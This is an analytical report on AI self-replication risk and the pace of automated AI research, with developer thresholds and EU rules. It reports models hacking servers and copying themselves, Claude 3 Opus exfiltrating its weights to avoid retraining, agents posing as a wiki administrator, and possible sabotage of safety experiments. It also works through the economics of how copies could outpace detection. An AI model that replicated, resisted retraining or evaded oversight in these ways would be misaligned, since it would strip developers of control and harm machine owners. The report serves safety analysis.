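Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain computing resources, run copies of itself on them and persist without human help. People usually compare it with a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human input, or with an epidemic. It also resembles a criminal business, since copies that rent computers have to earn money to pay for them. Worms, epidemics and criminal businesses have been documented for a long time, but models have so far replicated only in tests, mostly against easy targets.

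The main worry is that nobody could switch such a model off. A developer can stop a misbehaving model in its own data centre, but someone would have to find and disable every copy running on other people's machines. In 2024 METR described this threat as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the analysis, reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. But METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for replication than to tests of general autonomy and adaptability. That order is sensible because a model would need both abilities to survive on its own, and both matter for other risks.

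### The stages of replication

The AI Security Institute divided replication into four parts when it built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. A model has to obtain money or computers, get a copy of its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that it needs to run), start a working copy on the new computer, and keep that copy running for a long time. These stages differ considerably for a worm, a disease and a criminal business.

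| Stage | Worm or botnet | Infectious disease | Criminal business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Breaks into computers at almost no cost | Uses the host's cells | Pays for them out of income |
| Getting a copy of itself | Easy, because the program is small | Easy, because each particle carries its genes | Has to recruit and train people |
| Starting a working copy | Works on systems its author planned for | Works in hosts it can infect | New staff can improvise |
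| Persisting | Until someone cleans the machine | Until the host recovers or dies | Until police or losses close it |

Worms are the closest match to autonomous replication, and *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. The Morris worm of 1988, Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017 all spread through weaknesses that their creators had chosen in advance. Conficker also turned the computers it infected into a botnet, a group of machines that someone can control remotely. Security companies blocked the web addresses its controllers needed, but infected machines stayed online for years.

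A large model would be much harder to spread than these worms were. WannaCry was a few megabytes and ran on ordinary Windows computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, tested a Qwen model that had about 119 gigabytes of weights and needed two high-end data-centre chips. Moving that much data over a 100-megabit connection takes more than two and a half hours. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources.

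Smaller models are easier to copy between computers but make more mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768-megabyte model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

The comparison with worms can also understate the danger, because a model can adapt. Defenders have been able to stop worms by patching a fixed set of flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. With the help of published security notices, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended. Patching one flaw would not stop a worm like this, though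 *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching still cut off its routes.

Diseases also adapt, but through random mutation, whereas a model can pass on what it has learned. In tests at Anthropic, notes inherited from earlier copies raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Defenders can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup, which doctors can't do with a patient. But computers don't recover by themselves, so a device that nobody looks after, such as an old television box, may stay infected.

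A model that rents its computers could go bankrupt, as a criminal business can but a worm cannot. The model differs from a criminal gang mainly in labour. The gang has to find people it trusts, who want a share of the money and may talk to the police, while the model can add a worker by copying a file. But the gang can send a person when a bank or landlord wants to meet the customer.

### When a population of copies grows

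Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. For a model, let *R* be the average number of successors a copy starts before someone removes it. One copy then leads to an average of *R*ⁿ copies in generation *n*.

If *R* is 1.2, the twentieth generation has about 38 copies (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.3), and there have been about 225 copies in total. If *R* is 0.8, the expected number in the twentieth generation is about 0.01. The line dies out after an average of five copies, including the first.

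A line with *R* above 1 can still die out early by chance. Suppose the number of successors each copy produces follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. A single copy's line then has about a 69% chance of dying out. But if ten copies escape independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%. Preventing repeated escapes therefore matters even if most of the lines would die out.

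In the simplest model of an epidemic, *R* falls in proportion to the share of hosts that can still catch the disease. To stop the growth, defenders have to protect more than 1 − 1/*R* of the machines, which is 17% if *R* is 1.2 and 67% if *R* is 3. A machine counts as protected only if it resists every attack the AI model can devise, so this threshold is harder to reach against an adaptive worm than against WannaCry.

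### How income, computing costs and detection set the number

For copies that rent their computers, *R* depends on what each copy can save before someone removes it. Let *i* be a copy's daily income, *c* its daily computing cost, *t* the average number of days until removal, and *K* the cost of setting up one successor, including failed attempts. If it spends everything it saves on successors, then:

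*R* = (*i* − *c*) × *t* / *K*

Air and colleagues put the price of one A100, an older data-centre chip that can run a smaller Qwen model, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, the chip costs $36 a day. The other figures in this table, including the $200 setup cost, are invented.

| Case | Income per day | Computing per day | Days until removal | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $36 | 10 | 1.2 |
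| Lower income | $52 | $36 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Dearer computing | $60 | $44 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Faster detection | $60 | $36 | 6.7 | 0.8 |

Growth would turn into decline if income fell by 13%, computing costs rose by 22%, or the time to removal were cut by a third. Income per copy would probably fall as the copies multiplied, because copies running the same fraud would compete for victims and banks would learn to recognise it. At about ten days per generation, reaching 38 copies would take more than six months. A model that earned $200 a day would be much harder to stop, since its *R* would start at 8.2.

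Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing if the copies steal computing power instead of renting it. *R* is then the number of attempts a copy makes before removal, multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If a copy survives for ten days and makes one attempt an hour, only 0.5% of its attempts need to succeed for *R* to reach 1.2. If defenders remove it after three hours, 40% must succeed for the same *R*.

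Air and colleagues argue that models could spread faster than companies respond, because each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company took ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median comes from a 2024 report on ordinary intrusions. A copy that transfers 119 gigabytes and then keeps using expensive chips should be easier to notice, at least where someone is monitoring the machines. Air and colleagues also think the main obstacle to spreading would probably be finding suitable machines, because few servers on the internet have the right chips.

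### What the early tests showed

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, the blogger bernardogv gives the success rates as 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The Fudan group reported 70% for a smaller Qwen model in a later paper.

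The claim was much broader than the test. In the later study, the researchers gave the model direct access to the target computer, so it didn't have to break in or pay for anything. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* points out that the original system did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, although it did copy its weights and adjust when something went wrong. Copying weights to a machine that is already available is a real step, but system administrators do it routinely. The models showed they could do the third of the four stages.

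RepliBench, published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, tested more stages, but only separately. It concluded that the five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded on many components. They were good at obtaining computing power from simulated providers, and worse at setting up copies and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, counting a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. On that measure, a model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt scores 50%. Those odds may not hinder an agent that can retry unnoticed, but they would hinder one that loses its account after its first mistake.

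The AI Security Institute cautioned that a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The test was therefore most useful for showing that a model probably could not replicate, and it becomes less useful as models improve. Air and colleagues cite the institute's later figures, in which success on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

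*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the later Fudan paper and RepliBench and called the evidence "speculative". It judged that the Fudan paper weakly supported the claim that models can replicate and that RepliBench weakly opposed it. Neither had shown a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles.

### Three experiments from 2026

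Researchers have since combined breaking in with copying. None of their targets had active defences.

| | Air and colleagues (May) | Guan and colleagues (June) | Zhou and Freeman (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Web servers, each with one easy flaw | 33 virtual machines, all vulnerable | 8 emulated Android devices |
| What spread | Qwen models | An agent built on an open-weight model | A model with 8 billion parameters |
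| Best result | 81% of attempts | 20.4 machines on average in a week | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 runs |
| Main help given | Name of the target | Prepared copying tools | A debugging port with no password |

The 81% in the first column is the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. GPT-5.4 also installed a Qwen model and succeeded in 33% of attempts. The result shows that they could do the technical work of spreading a model, though neither copied itself. Both percentages exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, so it completed the task in only 15% of all runs.

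Some Qwen models copied themselves. The best, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. In one demonstration it spread in a chain from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. But in separate tests of a larger Qwen model, the success rate was only 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each step, all three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

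Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. His criticism is fair for the models of May 2026. But Claude's success rate had risen from 6% to 81% across two generations released nine months apart, and OpenAI's Astra models have since taken over a carefully secured test network in every completed run. Breaking into an undefended network is probably no longer the hard part for the strongest models.

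Guan and colleagues' worm ran for seven days in each of 15 experiments and reached up to seven generations. The agent correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. It then copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, using tools the researchers wrote because the model kept making errors when installing software unaided.

This is still the best available comparison with an epidemic. If each copy had started about 1.5 others, five generations would have produced roughly the observed 20 copies. But the number of infected machines grew linearly at first, whereas an epidemic with plenty of hosts grows exponentially. Nobody removed copies, so the experiment doesn't establish whether *R* would exceed 1 in a defended network. The worm's language model ran on a shared pool of chips during these experiments. In a separate test on machines with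 their own chips, the full installation succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

### Replicating on television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a model needs data-centre chips. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

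Zhou and Freeman also tested the difficult step of getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters managed this on 8 of 9 hardware types. GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, then spread from device to device in the test network, but like Claude in Palisade's study, it installed a different, smaller model instead of copying itself. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security measures. Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and say that no full rogue replicator exists yet. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate.

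Kimwolf, an existing botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, gives an idea of the possible scale. With 15 boxes per copy, two million television boxes could run about 133,000 copies. At the measured speed, they would produce 52,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as a few dozen H100 chips. At Air and colleagues' prices, renting those chips would cost roughly $65 to $160 an hour. A criminal who only wanted computing power would do better to rent it. The television boxes would be useful to a model or an attacker who wanted copies nobody could switch off centrally.

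The spread would also be slow compared with worms such as WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it were three days, the infection would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million. Defenders could do a lot in that time if they noticed early, though owners of cheap television boxes rarely install updates, and often none are available.

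### Why OpenAI studies replication but doesn't track it

Before April 2025, OpenAI tracked replication, self-improvement and long-range autonomy together in a category called Model Autonomy. It then split the category and kept tracking only self-improvement, because it considered the threat models for the other two immature.

The definition it adopted is very narrow. A model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Hacking is a tracked capability, so a model that spread by breaking into computers would count under cybersecurity instead. None of the three experiments from 2026 fits the definition, which mainly covers models that fund themselves, for example through fraud. There is much less evidence about such models.

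Anthropic has also given replication a smaller role. According to Air and colleagues, the company's first policy made the ability a trigger for stronger safeguards, its 2024 policy reduced it to a "checkpoint", and its 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. Both companies lowered its priority while test scores were rising. Their position is easier to defend if dangerous replication always requires strong hacking skills, because a model with those skills already needs safeguards. It doesn't cover a model that is competent at fraud but only mediocre at hacking.

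Karnofsky's main list of threats also leaves out replication, probably because his tests start from how much damage a capability could do, and nobody can estimate the damage from replication without specifying what the copies are doing.

Others, including the AI Security Institute, treat replication as a possible step towards a model evading human control. Assessing that risk also requires asking whether a model would try to replicate. The institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but researchers have provoked them. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Wiblin, discussing a METR report, suggests that models might seize computing power for a more ordinary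 reason, because developers train them to solve problems by whatever means they can find.

Some attempts at replication may not involve disobedience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of it. Starting more copies is a normal way for an engineer to handle heavy traffic, but it becomes a safety problem when the agent ignores a resource limit or an instruction not to spread.

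### Would it be a crime if a human did it?

Besides cyberattacks, California's SB 53 covers some acts by a model, such as theft, that would be crimes if a human did them. Comparing these acts with human crimes is practical because courts already know what theft is and don't need a new theory of machine misconduct.

Comparison with human crimes works well when a model breaks the law to get servers or money for its copies. Breaking into a server is a cyberattack, and taking money by deception is a form of theft in California. But a model could also earn money honestly and use it to rent a server, which would not be a crime if a human did it. Criminal law has no offence of copying oneself, because people can't do it. SB 53 partly covers this case with a separate clause on models that evade the control of their developer or user. The law's thresholds for deaths or property damage apply in every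 case.

Intent is a further difficulty, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the same act can be theft or an honest mistake. An engineer who copies a company's files to a second server to keep a service running is not a thief. If a model does this after being told not to, a court would have to imagine what a human in its place would have known and intended. OpenAI's definition of replication avoids some of this difficulty by including illegal acts whether someone instructed the model or it acted "at its own initiative".

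### Models as corporate insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers to compare models with employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat models like insiders who have access to important systems. Even a well-meaning insider can make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence. Companies already know how to limit this risk. They give each person an identity, restrict what that person can reach, record their actions and keep systems separate. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports seven rules, including one that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

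The journalist Glyn Moody argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. In one incident Moody describes, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and posed as its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did. A headline about rogue agents draws attention to the software's character, when readers might do better to ask who was supervising it and why the company waited.

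Nadella's comparison mostly holds despite this objection, because it depends on access, not motives. But it has other limits. Dismissing an employee ends that one person's access, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same weakness, and revoking an account doesn't stop a copy that has already escaped. Employees also have salaries, reputations and freedom to lose. Insider controls are therefore most useful for preventing the first escape, as they might have been in the Hugging Face incident. They would do little to lower *R* among copies on other people's machines.

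### Harm without growth

Copies of a model would do some harm even if they did nothing beyond spreading. The Morris worm carried no destructive instructions, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many became too slow to use. Copies of a model would use far more computing power than that worm did, and the machines' owners would have to pay for electricity and cleanup. The harm would be on the scale of ordinary cybercrime, well below OpenAI's standard of severe harm.

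Most of the possible damage comes from what the copies do. If each copy causes $10,000 of fraud before someone removes it, 38 copies cause $380,000 and a million cause $10 billion. Replication can multiply harm even when the line of copies is certain to die out. With *R* below 1, each escape leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) copies, which is 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A regulator who checked only whether *R* exceeded 1 would treat all three values as safe.

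Replication also makes other mistakes harder to correct. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can normally withdraw the model, but not copies it doesn't control. This is a stronger reason to worry than the stolen electricity, and it applies even to copies that seem harmless when they escape. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

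## Automated AI research compared with the past pace of progress

Some developers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models, which then help even more. No past disaster shows how bad this could be, in the way that NotPetya gives some idea of the damage a cyberattack can do. Developers instead compare models with the human researchers who would otherwise do the work, or compare the pace of progress with that of earlier years. A comparison with 2024, for example, can only show that progress is unusually fast, and someone then has to argue separately that this is dangerous.

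### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning and requires only stronger security.

OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches its Critical threshold, which it can do in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is to work as a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is to cause a "generational" improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this shorter time, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks.

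That baseline depends on which dates you count. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in early December. It announced o3 later that December but didn't release it until April 2025. The gap is about 14 weeks from the o1 preview to the o3 announcement, 19 weeks between the full releases, and 31 weeks from the o1 preview to the o3 release. A fifth of the time could therefore be about three to six weeks.

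The lagging indicator would also be met late. If "several months" means four, a model working at the Critical pace would produce about four generations before it met the condition, which is about 80 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace. Unless the other condition was met first, OpenAI would halt only after the period it was most worried about had begun.

### Other yardsticks for the same ability

Karnofsky's warning level is AI that either can do everything a top company's main research teams do at a similar total cost, or leads to dramatically faster progress than in 2022–2024. He chose those years because progress and investment were high and the data are good. This fast baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, though he doesn't specify how much faster progress must be to count as "dramatically" faster.

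Under Anthropic's current policy, its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

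*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop with 20 participants, proposed a different test. Under this test, AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would.

| Threshold | Compared with human researchers | Compared with past progress |
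|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A good assistant for everyone, against 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Five times the pace of 2024 |
| Karnofsky | All the work of the top teams, at similar cost | "Dramatic" acceleration from 2022–2024 |
| Anthropic | All its researchers and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the expected pace and the fastest pace without significant AI help |
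| Clymer and colleagues | Worth more than half the staff | None |

The speed-up implied by the layoff test depends on how much research slows when people leave. If output is proportional to staff, AI has to double output to pass. If output grows with the square root of staff, losing half the staff cuts output by only 29%, and AI passes once it has raised output by 41%. The test may also overstate what AI added, because a team that has reorganised its work around a tool can lose more by giving it up than it gained by adopting it.

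### Why Anthropic changed its wording

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, but as Anthropic (2026) explained in April, readers could also take it to mean that researchers became twice as productive.

Its policy illustrates the difference with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Better research tools don't directly produce more chips. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that.

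In July, Anthropic also clarified that a steady or slowing pace of AI progress wouldn't cross its threshold, even if AI contributes a large share of it, because the trend might simply continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of AI capabilities rises by 10 points a year. Without AI tools it would now rise by only 6, because the easy discoveries have run out, but AI adds the other 4. Progress is 67% faster than it would be without AI but no faster than last year, so it doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

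This is reasonable for detecting runaway growth. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace stayed normal and the models couldn't yet replace everyone.

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. A separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work covers some of the same danger, but Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold, which served as an early warning, when it was becoming harder to rule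 out that a model had crossed it.

### What developers and METR have measured

The most direct measurement of pace comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

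At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than a runaway loop. Both statements could be true if AI's help has offset a slowdown elsewhere, as in the example of the 10-point index. AI's contribution may also have grown since October. The safety report is the better evidence on pace because its purpose was to measure acceleration, whereas an executive has some reason to sound impressive in an interview about new products.

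OpenAI has mostly reported whether its models reach its thresholds. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three models High for hacking and biology, but none High for self-improvement. In November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed tests for the High level of self-improvement, while its hacking tests already targeted the Critical level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also lists an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index can show whether progress is speeding up, but not why.

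Release dates are a poor measure of the pace of progress. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 at intervals of about 8 and 11 weeks, roughly half its 20-week baseline. But a company decides when to release a model and what to call it, so a new version need not be as large an improvement as the one from o1 to o3.

METR's 2024 test RE-Bench directly compared several AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved enormously since then, so the scores are out of date, but they still show why a claim that AI "matches a human researcher" needs to specify a time limit.

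In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to today's. The programmers' mistake is more relevant, because Clymer and colleagues suggest treating staff opinions of AI's helpfulness as one sign of automation. A company that relied on such opinions could be wrong even about whether AI was helping.

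### From most of the code to a little more progress

The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, which may be why people quote it so often. That share can be very high while the pace of progress hardly changes.

In an invented research project of 100 days, people spend 30 days writing code, 50 waiting for experiments to run and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI then writes 90% of the code and cuts the coding time from 30 days to 6. The project now takes 76 days, so research is 1.32 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

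overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 1.43, because the other 70 days would remain.

Faster projects also speed up only part of AI progress. In Anthropic's baseline, half of progress comes from computing power (on a logarithmic scale) and half from better algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.32 times as fast and computing power grows as before, total progress is 1.16 times as fast. In this example, a headline could report AI's effect on AI research as 90% (the share of code AI writes), 32% (the research team's speedup) or 16% (the speedup in overall progress).

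The small effect depends on AI helping only with code. A model that chose better experiments could reduce the 50 days of waiting, and one that produced good ideas could reduce the remaining 20. The speed-up would then grow quickly, perhaps with little change in the share of code that AI writes, since that share was already close to its maximum.

### Separating AI's contribution from computing power and staff

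When progress speeds up, the company still has to work out why. Suppose the annual scaleup in Anthropic's example rises from 9-fold to 81-fold because the gains from computing power and from algorithms each rise from threefold to ninefold. Computing power accounts directly for half of the acceleration. It may also account for some of the other half, since researchers with more chips can run more experiments. If the company also hired 50% more researchers that year, even less of the improvement is clearly due to AI.

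The causes also affect each other. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips and staff. An accountant would list the chips and staff as spending, although AI helped earn the money for them.

Under Anthropic's policy, it only has to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the policy gives no percentage for "substantial". A low standard of proof makes sense for a warning, because certainty might come too late. But Anthropic itself judges what is plausible, and it could nearly always point to a new data centre as the main cause. Google's explanation for Argon's high score may well be right, but outsiders would need Google's figures on computing power and staff to check it.

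A company could learn more by running an experiment in which it withholds its newest model from a randomly chosen half of its research teams for three months and gives every team the same computing power. Comparing the two groups' results would separate AI's effect on a team from the effects of chips and hiring. However, teams share discoveries, so those without the model would still benefit from it indirectly. Few companies would want to slow down half their researchers while competing with rivals.

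### How faster progress could cause harm

OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can find and reduce them, including risks to human control of the model. Clymer and colleagues call this problem "adaptation lag". They say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

Suppose that, at the normal pace of progress, a company sees a warning sign 30 months before a model becomes dangerous, and its safeguards take 24 months to prepare. The safeguards are ready six months early. If progress doubles in speed, the danger arrives after 15 months, nine months before the safeguards are ready. At OpenAI's Critical pace, it arrives after six months, and the company is unprotected for 18 months.

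AI might also speed up the safeguards. It could help write monitoring software, but it can do little to speed up a vote in parliament. Fixed deadlines also become less useful as research speeds up. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. At five times the pace of 2024, 30 days would bring as much progress as five months did then.

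Outsiders may not see the acceleration. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release, so officials could miss what a company was doing with a model internally. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews that year to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, but it conducts those reviews itself.

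Karnofsky describes how faster AI research, harmless in itself, might lead to harm. A top team has a few hundred researchers, and models able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. AI might then quickly become far better at hacking or weapons design. New training methods might produce models with dangerous goals before anyone understood them. A country a few months ahead might gain a decisive military advantage. He calls the dangers from rogue AI and imbalances of power "speculative and highly debatable". Each route also requires a further step, such as an attacker obtaining the model, so the threshold still needs to be paired with a threat model of the eventual harm.

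OpenAI justified tracking self-improvement partly by its "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That is somewhat inconsistent with OpenAI's own requirement of a causal path to severe harm. Its threat model for self-improvement is not obviously more mature than those for autonomous replication, which it doesn't track, although the possible harm from self-improvement is probably larger.

Another good objection to using pace at all is that it is only a proxy for the gap between dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. A company that neglects safety can fall behind even if the pace stays constant, while a well-prepared one might cope with a doubling. Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is closer to the harm itself. AI crosses it if, with limited computing power and help from only a handful of people, it could improve enough within about a year to be able to kill tens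 of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement will ever happen, and it would be very hard to test for in advance.

Automation can also weaken oversight even if it doesn't speed up research. A model that does research could falsify a safety experiment or slip dangerous material into the data used to train its successor. That risk depends on how much the model does unchecked, so Google's figure of 88% is more informative about it than any measure of pace. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models had a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether a model has manipulated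 the evidence.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses pacing recursive self-improvement in *An Alien Mind* and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He published the essay three days after OpenAI released Astra. The company released the model with new safeguards about four weeks after suspecting that it was Critical for hacking. At the Critical pace for self-improvement, the next generation of models would have been ready by the time Astra was released.

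## Judging a model by earlier and rival models

Developers now release a new model every few months, and many of these are cheaper or slightly improved versions of a model they have already tested. Repeating every test on each version would take a lot of specialists' time and probably teach them little. A developer can instead compare the new model with an earlier one that it has judged safe enough. It can also argue that its model adds little risk because rivals already offer something just as dangerous. The EU has detailed rules for comparison with an earlier model, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each written clauses about their rivals.

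### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The rule is in the Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could count as similar to its predecessor for biological weapons but not for hacking.

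A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its risk was acceptable, and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has received the report. A model that went on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can skip this condition.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
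3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The developer can then rely on the comparison only if it foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm, and knows of no difference in architecture, tools, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk. If the developer is unsure about the scores or the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

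The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same for someone else's model only if the developer has everything needed to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. A company would struggle to show this for a rival's closed model, so it will mostly compare new models with its own earlier ones.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
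|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outsiders before release | Required, unless the company searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside testers after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| New report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model is similar for every risk |
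| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The company must still assess the risks itself, justify the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.
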